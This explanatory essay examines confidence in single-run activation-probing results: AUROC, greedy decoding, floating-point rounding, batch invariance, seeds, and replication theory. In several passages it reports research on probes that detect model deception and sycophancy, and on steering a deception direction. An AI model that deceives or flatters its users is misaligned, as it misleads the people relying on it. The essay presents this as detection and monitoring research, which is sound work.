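# Confidence in single-seed, inference-only probing results, and when determinism can replace repeated seeds

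## Activation probing, greedy decoding and seeds

Activation probing tests what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. A researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the numbers it computes at some internal point, and checks whether a simple classifier can recover the labels from those numbers. For a language model, the labels might mark whether a statement is true, whether an answer will be correct, or whether a conversation describes a dangerous situation. Probing takes little compute because the model doesn't need retraining and already computes these numbers when it runs.

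Many probing studies run one model over the data once and report one score. In much of machine learning, researchers repeat an experiment under several random seeds and report the spread. Those who probe a trained model often skip the repeats, reasoning that nothing in their run is random. Whether a single run is enough depends on what they want the score to show.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers then applied it to translation systems, sentence embeddings and image recognition, mostly because they had few other ways to see what these networks had learned. Belinkov criticized researchers for treating a good score as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of some information, often without defining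 these terms. Probes have since become practical tools as well, and Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, lists uses from detecting deception to monitoring deployed models for misuse.

### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists.

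The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new one, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Academic groups usually probe models with seven or eight billion learned parameters, or "weights". Models of this size have around thirty layers, and each activation has a few thousand entries. A probing study has to pick a layer and a position. Many studies use the last token of the prompt, because the activation there can contain information from all the tokens before it.

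### Two linear probes

Both of the common probes are linear: they turn an activation *x* into one number by taking a weighted sum of its entries. They differ in how they set the weights. Logistic regression learns them from labelled examples. It models the probability that *x* belongs to the positive class as

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *w* is a vector of weights as long as *x* and *b* is a constant. A solver picks the *w* and *b* that minimise

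$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

with *y* equal to 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The sum grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the right label. The last term, whose strength λ the researcher sets, keeps the weights small.

The other probe needs no solver. One takes the mean activation of the positive examples and subtracts the mean of the negative ones:

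$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \theta \cdot x$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe and explain why its direction can differ from the one logistic regression finds. Suppose truth lies along one direction in activation space, and a feature that varies independently of truth lies along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature because doing so separates the examples better. The difference of means does not tilt, since the feature averages out across the two classes. The logistic probe may therefore classify better, while the difference of means stays closer to the truth direction. For test data from the same distribution as the fitting data, Marks and Tegmark add the tilt by scoring with $\theta^{T}\Sigma^{-1}x$, where Σ is the within-class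 covariance of the activations. This is Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936. Some studies use both methods for different purposes. *CogBias* (2026), for example, uses the difference of means to steer the model and a logistic probe for evaluation.

Either probe can easily overfit. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) used activations with 3,584 entries but only 200 maths problems. With more entries than examples, logistic regression can nearly always separate the examples it was fitted on perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only the score on examples held out from fitting is informative. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) used 200 items for each combination of model and benchmark and found large gaps between fitting and test scores in several combinations.

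### What AUROC measures

The usual score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" (some papers write AUC). The name comes from a graph, but there is a plainer reading. Draw one positive and one negative case at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the positive one has the higher score. For $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases with scores *s*,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big)$$

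An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 means that every positive case scores above every negative one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers don't have to choose a threshold and can compare probes whose raw scores are on different scales.

AUROC can hide differences that matter at a particular review budget. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used probes to flag wrong answers for human review. They proved that AUROC amounts to averaging the share of errors caught over every possible review budget, from checking nothing to checking everything, whereas a real reviewer has only one budget. In one of their comparisons, on school maths problems, the AUROCs did not establish any difference between the probe and the model's own verdict on its answers. But when only 5% of the answers were reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the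 errors.

Papers also differ in which pairs they count when computing AUROC, so two AUROCs of 0.85 may not measure the same thing. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares passing attempts only with failing attempts at the same problem, so a probe can't raise its score by telling easy problems from hard ones.

### Greedy decoding, seeds and inference-only studies

To produce text, the model converts the last layer's activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder picks the next token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder may draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it may always choose the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Setting the "temperature" to 0 has the same effect as greedy decoding.

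Computers make random draws with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence that looks random. Hydari and Iqbal point out that even sampled text is a deterministic function of its inputs once the weights, input text, decoder settings, generator state and numerical environment are fixed. Greedy decoding doesn't use the generator at all. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, set a decoding seed of 1234 at temperature 0 and noted that it had no effect. It listed seven steps in its pipeline that consume randomness, and the other six all affected a reported number.

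Readers can't interpret "we used seed 42" without knowing which step the seed controls. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) are unusually explicit about this in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Their seed fixes the split between fitting and test data, the resampling used to compute error bars, the logistic-regression solver, and the starting weights of a third, more elaborate probe. It does not affect the generated text, which is decoded greedily and repeats exactly on the same hardware, though rounding can differ on another GPU.

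An inference-only study runs a model with fixed weights, though it may train a probe. Training the same architecture again from a different seed would produce different weights and perhaps a different probe score. Repeating the run on one finished model, however many times, provides no evidence about that variation.

Bajwa and Poesio's set-up is fairly typical of the recent literature. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one GPU and probed for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). They reported AUROCs with bootstrap intervals, which come from recomputing the AUROC on many random resamples of the test examples. Vera used the same kind of interval on three models of similar size. Oladri and colleagues probed a single 7B model for whether its reasoning would ever end. Their best layer reached an AUROC of 0.608 ± 0.080 across five splits of the data. They replaced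 any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so a probe that only guessed would average somewhat above 0.5.

Where researchers do repeat a run, they repeat quite different things:

- Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, used three decoding seeds for sampled text and no repeats for greedy text.
- *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) gives results from 100 runs, each with a fresh random subset of the sentences used to fit the probe.
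- In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), three seeds govern the data splits and the sampled text of the classification experiments. The experiments that intervene on the model keep one seed, and the researchers rely on a large held-out sample (617 items for steering) instead of averaging over seeds.

### One score, five claims

In a hypothetical study, researchers write 400 prompts, 200 in which some concept is present and 200 in which it is absent. They run one 8B model on each prompt once, with greedy decoding, and record the activation at the last prompt token in one layer. They split the prompts into five parts and score each part with a logistic regression probe fitted on the other four. The AUROC is 0.85, meaning that the probe scores the prompt with the concept higher in 34,000 of the 40,000 possible pairs of one prompt with the concept and one without. In their write-up, the researchers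 state with "high confidence" that the model represents the concept.

That phrase means nothing until the researchers name the claim it belongs to. The number might serve any of these, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The pipeline gives 0.85 on these 400 prompts.
2. It would give about 0.85 on new prompts of the same kind.
3. The probe tracks the concept, and not a surface cue that happens to accompany it.
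4. Other models show the same.
5. The model uses the information that the probe reads.

Claim 1 is about repeatability, which one can check by running everything again. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) reports identical outputs from every model across two independent jobs on the same type of GPU. But when Oladri and colleagues reran their 200 competition problems with the same greedy configuration, the share on which the model finished its reasoning rose from 56.5% to 62.0%. They attribute this to sampling variability, which seems doubtful because the problems were the same and greedy decoding draws no samples. Rounding differences or a code change seem more likely.

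Claim 2 treats the 400 prompts as a sample from a larger population. Rerunning the same prompts provides no evidence about this claim, but a bootstrap interval does, provided the prompts resemble a random draw from that population.

Claim 3 is at risk when the labels correlate with something simpler. Marks and Tegmark warned that probes for truth may pick up other features that correlate with truth in the fitting data. Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe reached 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind it was fitted on, but 0.706 on role-playing scenarios, where the lie was in the wording of the answer instead of in the instructions. They also question their own sycophancy scores, because flattery and sincere agreement both echo the user and they did not test whether the probes could distinguish them. The rival explanation can also be a deeper property of the model. Gulati and Wunder's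 probe predicts errors, but the model usually judges an answer correct when it is correct, and incorrect when it is not, so the data cannot show whether the probe picks up correctness or the model's judgment of it. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be answered without a comparison, such as the control score that the same pipeline reaches once the property of interest is removed.

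Testing claim 4 requires other models. On the same role-playing data where Bajwa and Poesio's 8B model gave 0.706, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier reported 0.964 with a 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that size explains the gap, but they ran only one model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies one layer of the small model GPT-2 on one task, states in its limitations section that its empirical content "does not, on its own, generalize". Although claim 4 comes after claim 3 in the list, it can hold while claim 3 is false, because a surface cue in the prompts is present for every model that reads them.

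Claim 5 goes furthest beyond what the number measures. As Belinkov stresses, the probe and the model are trained separately, and the probe may use information that plays no part in the model's output. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a linear probe could recover where the experimenters had disturbed the activations even when the model reported the wrong location.

Evidence that a model uses what a probe finds has to come from an intervention such as steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and observing what changes. Bajwa and Poesio tried this with deception on the role-playing scenarios. Steering with the difference-of-means direction shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive but hardly changed the replies it wrote. A second language model graded those replies for deceptiveness from 1 to 10, and the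 scores moved by at most 1.3 points.

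## Does greedy decoding make a run repeatable?

Claim 1, that the pipeline gives 0.85 on these 400 prompts, needs evidence even though decoding is greedy. Greedy decoding draws nothing at random, so the same weights and prompts produce the same numbers as long as the batch size, software, hardware and number format also stay the same. Changing any of these usually shifts the activations slightly. If the model is also generating text, the shift can change one word and then everything after it.

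### From rounding to a different word

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Each addition rounds its result, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Language models mostly run in one of three formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, including 23 for the digits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits. FP16 uses 10 of them for the digits, while BF16 uses only 7 so that it can represent a much wider range of sizes.

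Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives a sum that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then changes nothing. In FP32 both orders give the same total. These rounding differences can arise at many points in a model, because it computes activations from sums with thousands of terms, layer after layer.

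The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on the GPU. A kernel may split a long sum into parts to keep the hardware busy. The most efficient split depends on the GPU and the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives evidence against a popular explanation, shared by Yuan and colleagues, that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results every time, and a typical language model performs no operation during inference that depends on thread timing. But the result of multiplying one row by a matrix can change when the row is multiplied together with 2,047 others. A server that receives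 exactly the same requests will therefore return the same text, but someone who sends a single prompt to a shared server can't control what else arrives at that moment, so their output varies unpredictably. Researchers who run a fixed script on their own GPU mostly avoid this.

Rounding affects the text through the logits, the scores from which the decoder picks the next token. For logits between 8 and 16, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0625 apart. In this invented example, the model has to choose between "know" and "have":

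| | Logit of "know" | Logit of "have" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, before final rounding | 12.471 | 12.467 | |
| Prompt alone, rounded to BF16 | 12.5000 | 12.4375 | "know" |
| Prompt in a batch of 32, before final rounding | 12.468 | 12.470 | |
| Prompt in a batch of 32, rounded to BF16 | 12.4375 | 12.5000 | "have" |

The batch moved each logit by only 0.003, but both crossed a rounding boundary at 12.46875 as a result. The two words, "know" and "have", come from a real flip that Yuan and colleagues recorded. "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

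Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition for a flip. Let *z* be the logits in one configuration, *a* the winning token, *b* a rival, and Δ the change in a logit when the configuration changes. Then *b* overtakes *a* when

$$\Delta(b) - \Delta(a) > z(a) - z(b)$$

In the rounded example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.0625. The condition explains why the gap between the top two logits matters more than the total rounding error. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 outputs from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Where the outputs diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of 59 cases the two were exactly tied. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap was 5.9. Error accumulated in the model's layers in both groups and did not distinguish them.

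Once a token has flipped, it becomes part of the input for every later token, and the two texts usually drift apart.

### How much greedy text changes

Thinking Machines asked a 235B model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City".

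Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five maths and programming benchmarks. They used greedy decoding under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps, on the AIME'24 maths competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the settings was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of the MATH500 benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

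For a model that writes at length, these numbers make rounding a plausible explanation for the net change of 11 problems in 200 in Oladri and colleagues' rerun, but nobody has checked whether rounding caused it.

Du and colleagues changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, on the same GPU. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 49% and 100% of the outputs changed. Average accuracy can stay almost the same despite such changes. One 3B model solved 27 of 100 maths problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but nine problems were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. A Llama model of similar size, which solved 66%, switched between right and wrong on only 2% of problems.

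Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four kinds of batch. With eight copies of the prompt in the batch, the output diverged from the solo output at token 58. The other three batches matched the solo output. When Verma later repeated the sweep five times, this model produced the same text every time. The example shows that batching can change a greedy output, but it can't be used to estimate how often outputs change. Verma's larger comparisons can, at least for the tested setups. One switched between two libraries that implement the attention step, and another turned on prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when several prompts begin the same way.

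| What changed between runs | Model and task | Greedy texts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Du and colleagues) | TinyLlama, school maths, BF16 | 0% |
| Nothing (Verma) | Qwen3-8B, school maths | 0.9% |
| GPU type, GPU count and batch size (Yuan and colleagues) | 7B reasoning model, MATH500, FP32 | 2.2% in at least one of 12 settings |
| GPU type, GPU count and batch size (Yuan and colleagues) | 7B reasoning model, MATH500, BF16 | over 90% in at least one of 12 settings |
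| BF16 to FP16 (Du and colleagues) | TinyLlama, school maths | 59% |
| Attention library (Verma) | Qwen3-8B, school maths | 55% |
| Prefix caching on or off (Verma) | Qwen3-8B, school maths | 51.5% |

The near-zero rates for unchanged reruns support Thinking Machines' explanation over the thread-timing one. Verma doesn't explain the remaining 0.9%, but the serving software may have grouped the prompts differently from run to run.

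These shares depend on the length of the text, since each token can flip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted flips per token instead. They compared a 0.5B model's next-token choices at 32,640 positions, first with each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed 320 choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. At the BF16 rate of about 1%, some 63% of 100-token texts would contain at least one flip if flips were independent. In another FP16 run, all 62 flips occurred where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other, which was true of only 4.3% of positions.

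### Activations from prompts and from generated text

How much this affects a probe depends on which tokens it reads. If it reads the last token of a fixed prompt, the model processes the same tokens in every run, so the activations can differ only through rounding. If it reads generated tokens, a flipped token changes the probe's input, and the probe may be reading a different sentence.

Khatri measured both cases directly, which earlier work on greedy decoding had not done. He used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and all three number formats. He fitted each of 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam under one configuration and tested it under the others. He measured accuracy and counted how many yes-or-no classifications changed when the same probe was applied to the same example from two runs.

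At the last prompt token, accuracy differed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, almost all in examples where the two runs had generated different tokens. The rate was 12.9% in those examples and 0.15% in examples where the recorded tokens matched. When Khatri used FP32 and changed only the batch size, no verdict changed in 201,960 evaluations.

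Averaged over pairs of runs, AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points (0.0005 on the scale from 0 to 1) at any position. In the hypothetical study with an AUROC of 0.85, that would be 20 of the 40,000 positive-negative pairs. Since that study uses only prompts, floating-point rounding is very unlikely to change the second decimal of its AUROC.

Changing the batch size in BF16 altered 2.1% of the models' first generated tokens but only 0.14% of the probe predictions for the same prompts. A model has more than 100,000 tokens to select from, and the top two are often nearly tied, whereas a probe has only two classes, which are usually well separated.

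Khatri's result supports only limited conclusions. Sentiment and spam are easy tasks, and a probe for something subtler may have many more examples near its decision boundary. Production servers use much larger batches than 16. Khatri also fitted each probe only once, so the study can't show whether changing the probe-training seed would cause a difference of more or less than 0.47 points. Methods that rely on which activations are closest together are more sensitive to numerical differences. Even at the prompt, changing the batch size in BF16 altered some examples' sets of ten nearest neighbours.

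Labels can change even when the activations don't. Probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, like Gulati and Wunder's, get their labels from generated text. For the 3B model in Du and colleagues' comparison, switching from BF16 to FP16 would change the labels of 19 of 100 problems, even for a probe that reads only the prompt.

Saving the generated text solves most of this. Researchers can generate once, store the tokens and labels, and feed the stored tokens back to the model whenever they need activations. The activations are then subject only to rounding drift. Gulati and Wunder's software similarly replays the exact prompt in which the model judged its answer, and stops if the weights, tokenizer or prompt differ from those used for the recorded verdict. The stored text is still only one of several that the model could have written under slightly different settings.

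### Removing the variation, and what it costs

Thinking Machines addresses this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The company rewrote three operations that involve long sums: matrix multiplication, attention, and a normalisation step that rescales each activation. Its matrix multiplication uses one configuration for every matrix shape, which makes it about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Attention is harder because splitting a long text into pieces often makes the computation much faster. The new kernel fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so the order of addition doesn't depend on how many tokens the model processes at once.

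With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, they sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to an 8B model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, and their first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source inference system, adopted the approach.

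Batch-invariant kernels deal with differences caused by batch size and by how the software divides up a text, but another GPU or a new library version can still produce different numbers. FP32 helps with those too because it makes every rounding error much smaller, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each computation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged across their settings.

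Most probing studies don't need batch-invariant kernels, because a few hundred prompts on a private GPU can easily be run one at a time, or in a fixed order with a fixed batch size. The kernels are more useful for a probe that monitors live traffic, where the batch size changes constantly.

### Checking that a run repeats

Four checks cover the main sources of variation. Together they take little more than a few extra passes over the data. They support only claim 1, because the score can still change with new prompts or another model.

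1. **Run everything again unchanged.** Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty do this before every batch comparison, since otherwise they couldn't attribute a difference to batching. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, compared a model with itself before comparing it with versions trained further. It solved 12 of 889 programming questions both times, and no question changed from right to wrong or back. The rerun should include fitting the probe. Khatri repeated all of his probe training with the same seed and reproduced every accuracy exactly.

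2. **Change the batch size.** One alternative size isn't enough. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with texts of 384 tokens, a batch of 32 gave exactly the same logit gaps as running each text alone, while batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half of them. With 512 tokens none of the three batch sizes changed anything. Someone who tested only at 512 would wrongly conclude that the model was immune.

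3. **Change the precision**, preferably to FP32. This can expose a result that repeats perfectly and is still an artefact of rounding. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the small model Pythia-70M gives the same results on every run, but that BF16 raises its prediction loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Its logits are typically around 1,061, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are 8 apart, and the top two typically differ by only 0.73. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) has an example closer to probing. In two models that apply the same layers repeatedly, the contrast between candidate answers had exact plateaus in BF16. At higher precision the number of exact plateaus fell to zero. FP16 has its own hazard, a narrow range: in Khatri's runs, Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed it and most of the stored values were not valid numbers.

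4. **Compare the runs item by item.** For the activations *x* and *x′* of the same item in two runs, a useful measure is the relative distance

$$\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

At the last prompt token, Khatri's median distances after the batch size changed were between 0.005 and 0.013 in BF16, about 0.0015 in FP16, and below 0.000001 in FP32. A much larger distance suggests that the two runs processed different tokens, or that the code read the wrong layer or position. For generated text, researchers should first compare the tokens and report separately on the items where they match. Then they should count changed verdicts, because opposite changes cancel in an average. At the twentieth token in Khatri's data, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Accuracy changed by 0.31 points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed.

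For others to repeat the checks, a paper has to state the model version, GPU, inference engine and its version, number format, batch size, attention library and cache settings. Many papers don't even name the inference engine. Verma cites a survey of 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. Among those that released no code, only about 36% named the engine.

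## When a deterministic run can replace repeated seeds

Once researchers have checked that a run repeats, they often argue that repeated seeds would be pointless. Their argument has three premises:

- **P1.** No step in the pipeline makes a random draw that affects the result.
- **P2.** Running the pipeline again returns the same result.
- **P3.** The claim covers only what the researchers held fixed, or they sampled everything else in another way.

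If all three are true, further seeds add no information, and a reviewer has no reason to ask for them.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. Let *S* be the probe's score, *D* the set of items, *M* the model's weights, and *U* all the random draws that the pipeline makes. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid D, M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid D, M]\big)$$

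The first part comes from *U* alone, with the items and weights held fixed, and the second comes from using other items or another model. Averaging the score over *K* seeds divides the first part by *K* and leaves the second unchanged. Under P1 the first part is already zero, so extra seeds cannot reduce it further. The second part may still be large, so the argument requires P3.

People easily confuse P1 with P2, because fixing a seed secures P2 without P1. In the hypothetical study with 400 prompts and an AUROC of 0.85, the researchers split the prompts into five parts. If their script first shuffles the prompts with seed 42, every rerun gives 0.85, but seed 43 might give 0.84. P1 can also hold without P2, because greedy decoding makes no random draw, yet its text can change between requests to a shared server.

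Anyone can test P2 by rerunning the pipeline, and it doesn't have to hold to the last digit. The rounding differences in Khatri's runs, for example, changed the average AUROC too little to matter for a score reported to two decimals. P1 and P3 are harder to defend.

### Where a probing pipeline uses random numbers

Greedy decoding removes one random step, but a probing study can contain several others.

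| Step | What the seed changes | Does an inference-only study make this draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The tokens that the model writes | Only if it samples text |
| Data split | Which items fit the probe and which test it | Usually, unless a rule fixes the split |
| Probe fitting | The starting weights and the order of examples | Only for some probes |
| Control scores | The shuffled labels or random directions | Whenever it uses a random control |
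| Error bars | The bootstrap resamples | Usually, but this affects only the interval |
| Fine-tuning | The starting weights of any added parameters, and the order of the data | No, the model's developers made it earlier |
| Pretraining | The starting weights and the order of the data | No, the model's developers made it earlier |

Of all the seeds, researchers are most likely to overlook the one that sets the data split. Oladri and colleagues' AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.080 across five splits, each with about 40 test problems. Much of that spread probably comes from the small test sets. Trying more splits takes little compute, because the activations are already on disk and refitting a linear probe takes seconds. Researchers can also test each item with a probe fitted on all the others, which removes the need for a random split.

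For many linear probes, changing the seed does not change the result. The loss that logistic regression minimises is convex, and with a penalty λ above zero it has exactly one lowest point. A solver that runs until it reaches that point returns the same weights from any start. The default solver in scikit-learn does not use the seed at all. A difference-of-means probe is calculated directly, without a solver. With either probe and a fixed data split, running five "probe seeds" would give the same result five times.

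The starting point matters again if the solver stops early. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) used probes to find the understood subject of a verb, such as John as the subject of "leave" in "John promised Mary to leave". They tested each of 48 items in English, Chinese and German with a probe fitted on the other 47. They trained every probe for exactly 100 passes over the data, with no regularization penalty.

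With only 47 examples, far more activation entries than that, and no penalty, the loss usually has no lowest point. Once the probe separates the examples, larger weights always reduce the loss further. The gradient, which tells the solver how to change the weights, is

$$\sum_i \big(p(x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the fitting examples' activations, so under plain gradient descent the part of *w* at right angles to all of them keeps its random starting value. That part contributes to the held-out item's score. Lu and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient, so this result doesn't hold exactly for their probes, but the starting weights can still affect the score. A penalty on the weights would shrink the part at right angles to the activations towards zero.

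They fitted every probe under three seeds. The largest standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was 0.064, for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, and no other model exceeded 0.052. On 48 items, 0.064 corresponds to roughly three items. An accuracy near 0.57 on 48 independent items has a standard error of about 0.07 from the choice of items, so the seed mattered about as much as the items did for this model.

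This is enough to affect one of the paper's conclusions. Lu and colleagues report that in all seven models the probe did at least as well as the "LM-head readout", which applies the model's own output layer to earlier activations. For Gemma-4 E4B, the main table uses one of the three probe seeds and gives 0.604 for both methods, but the probe's average over all three seeds is 0.569, below the readout. The variation between seeds is too small to overturn the paper's largest result, a gap of 0.653 between what a probe could recover from a small Qwen model and how well the model answered. Without the extra seeds, readers could not tell which of these results depends on the choice of seed.

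Each of these scores is also the best over all layers and five combinations of token positions. A new seed can change which combination scores highest, so even a small effect on single probes can change the reported maximum.

Random controls need repeats too. Suppose the researchers in the hypothetical study shuffle the labels once and compute an AUROC. For $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases whose scores carry no information about the labels, the standard deviation of the AUROC is

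$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

With 200 positive and 200 negative examples, the AUROC under shuffled labels has a standard deviation of 0.029. One shuffle could easily give 0.54 or 0.46, so comparing the probe's 0.85 with a single shuffled score could put the difference off by a few hundredths in either direction.

The simplest test of P1 is to change every seed in the code at once. If the score changes, some step draws random numbers that affect it, and the researchers can find that step by changing the seeds one at a time. If the score stays the same to the last digit over several changes of seed, P1 very probably holds.

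### Random and fixed factors

Whether P3 holds depends on what the researchers claim. A framework from the philosopher Machery's *What Is a Replication?* (2020) can be used to make this precise. He divides an experiment into the units it studies (in psychology, usually people), the treatments they receive, the measurements, and the setting. Each of these is a random factor if the researchers used a sample and want to draw conclusions about the population it came from, and a fixed factor if they want to draw conclusions only about the levels they used.

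One of his examples is a 1995 experiment on probability reasoning, in which 60 participants worked on 15 problems in four formats. Participants and problems are both random factors, because the results are meant to generalise to other people and other problems. In a drug trial, the drug is normally a fixed factor, because the results aren't meant to generalise to other drugs.

Machery defines a replication as an experiment that draws new samples for the random factors of the original. It tests reliability, meaning whether the original experiment would usually give the same result. If an experiment instead changes a fixed factor or samples from a different population, he calls it an extension. Extensions test whether the original experiment supports its conclusion and how widely the phenomenon occurs.

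Under this account, which factors are random in the hypothetical study depends on the claim. If the researchers claim that the probe would score about 0.85 on new prompts of the same kind, the prompts are a random factor and the model is fixed. Writing 400 new prompts would replicate the study, and running another model would extend it. If they claim that 8B chat models in general represent the concept, the model is also a random factor, and they have a sample of one. The usual variance formula divides by the sample size minus one, so the variance between models is undefined with only one model. Researchers who don't report this variance sometimes write as if it were zero.

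Greedy decoding does no sampling, so the decoding seed is not a random factor under either claim. Rerunning the same pipeline with a new decoding seed therefore tests repeatability and is not a replication in Machery's sense.

In *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, Yarkoni (2020) argues that most statistical tests in psychology treat too few things as sampled, which greatly inflates false positive rates and leads researchers to sweeping verbal conclusions that their statistics don't support. The claim "language models represent deception linearly" has the same problem if it rests on one model and one set of prompts. A bootstrap over the prompts gives a correct interval for a narrower claim about that model and similar prompts.

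#### Objections to Machery's account

Two replies dispute parts of this account. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that Machery's view of what replications do and how to classify them differs little from an existing "functional" account. They also think that he restricts too much what people may conclude from replications, because he misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalisation. Finally, they argue that the dispute over kinds of replication is partly about values and how science should spend its resources, which Machery's reading leaves out.

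The objection about sampling matters most for probing, because researchers almost never draw prompts at random from a defined population. They usually write the prompts themselves or have a language model write them. If only random sampling could justify a generalisation, nearly every probing result would apply only to the prompts tested. But people can also generalise from background knowledge. Chemists measure the melting point of one pure sample of a metal and apply it to all pure samples, because they know that the melting point hardly varies between them. Similar evidence can support P3. For example, Khatri's measurements give other researchers some reason to ignore batch size when they read activations from prompts. No comparable evidence shows that probe scores are the same for every model or every way of writing the prompts.

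Writing new prompts takes an afternoon, but pretraining another 8B model costs more than most academic groups can spend. A reviewer who asks for "more seeds" should therefore consider both how much a factor is likely to vary and how hard it is to resample.

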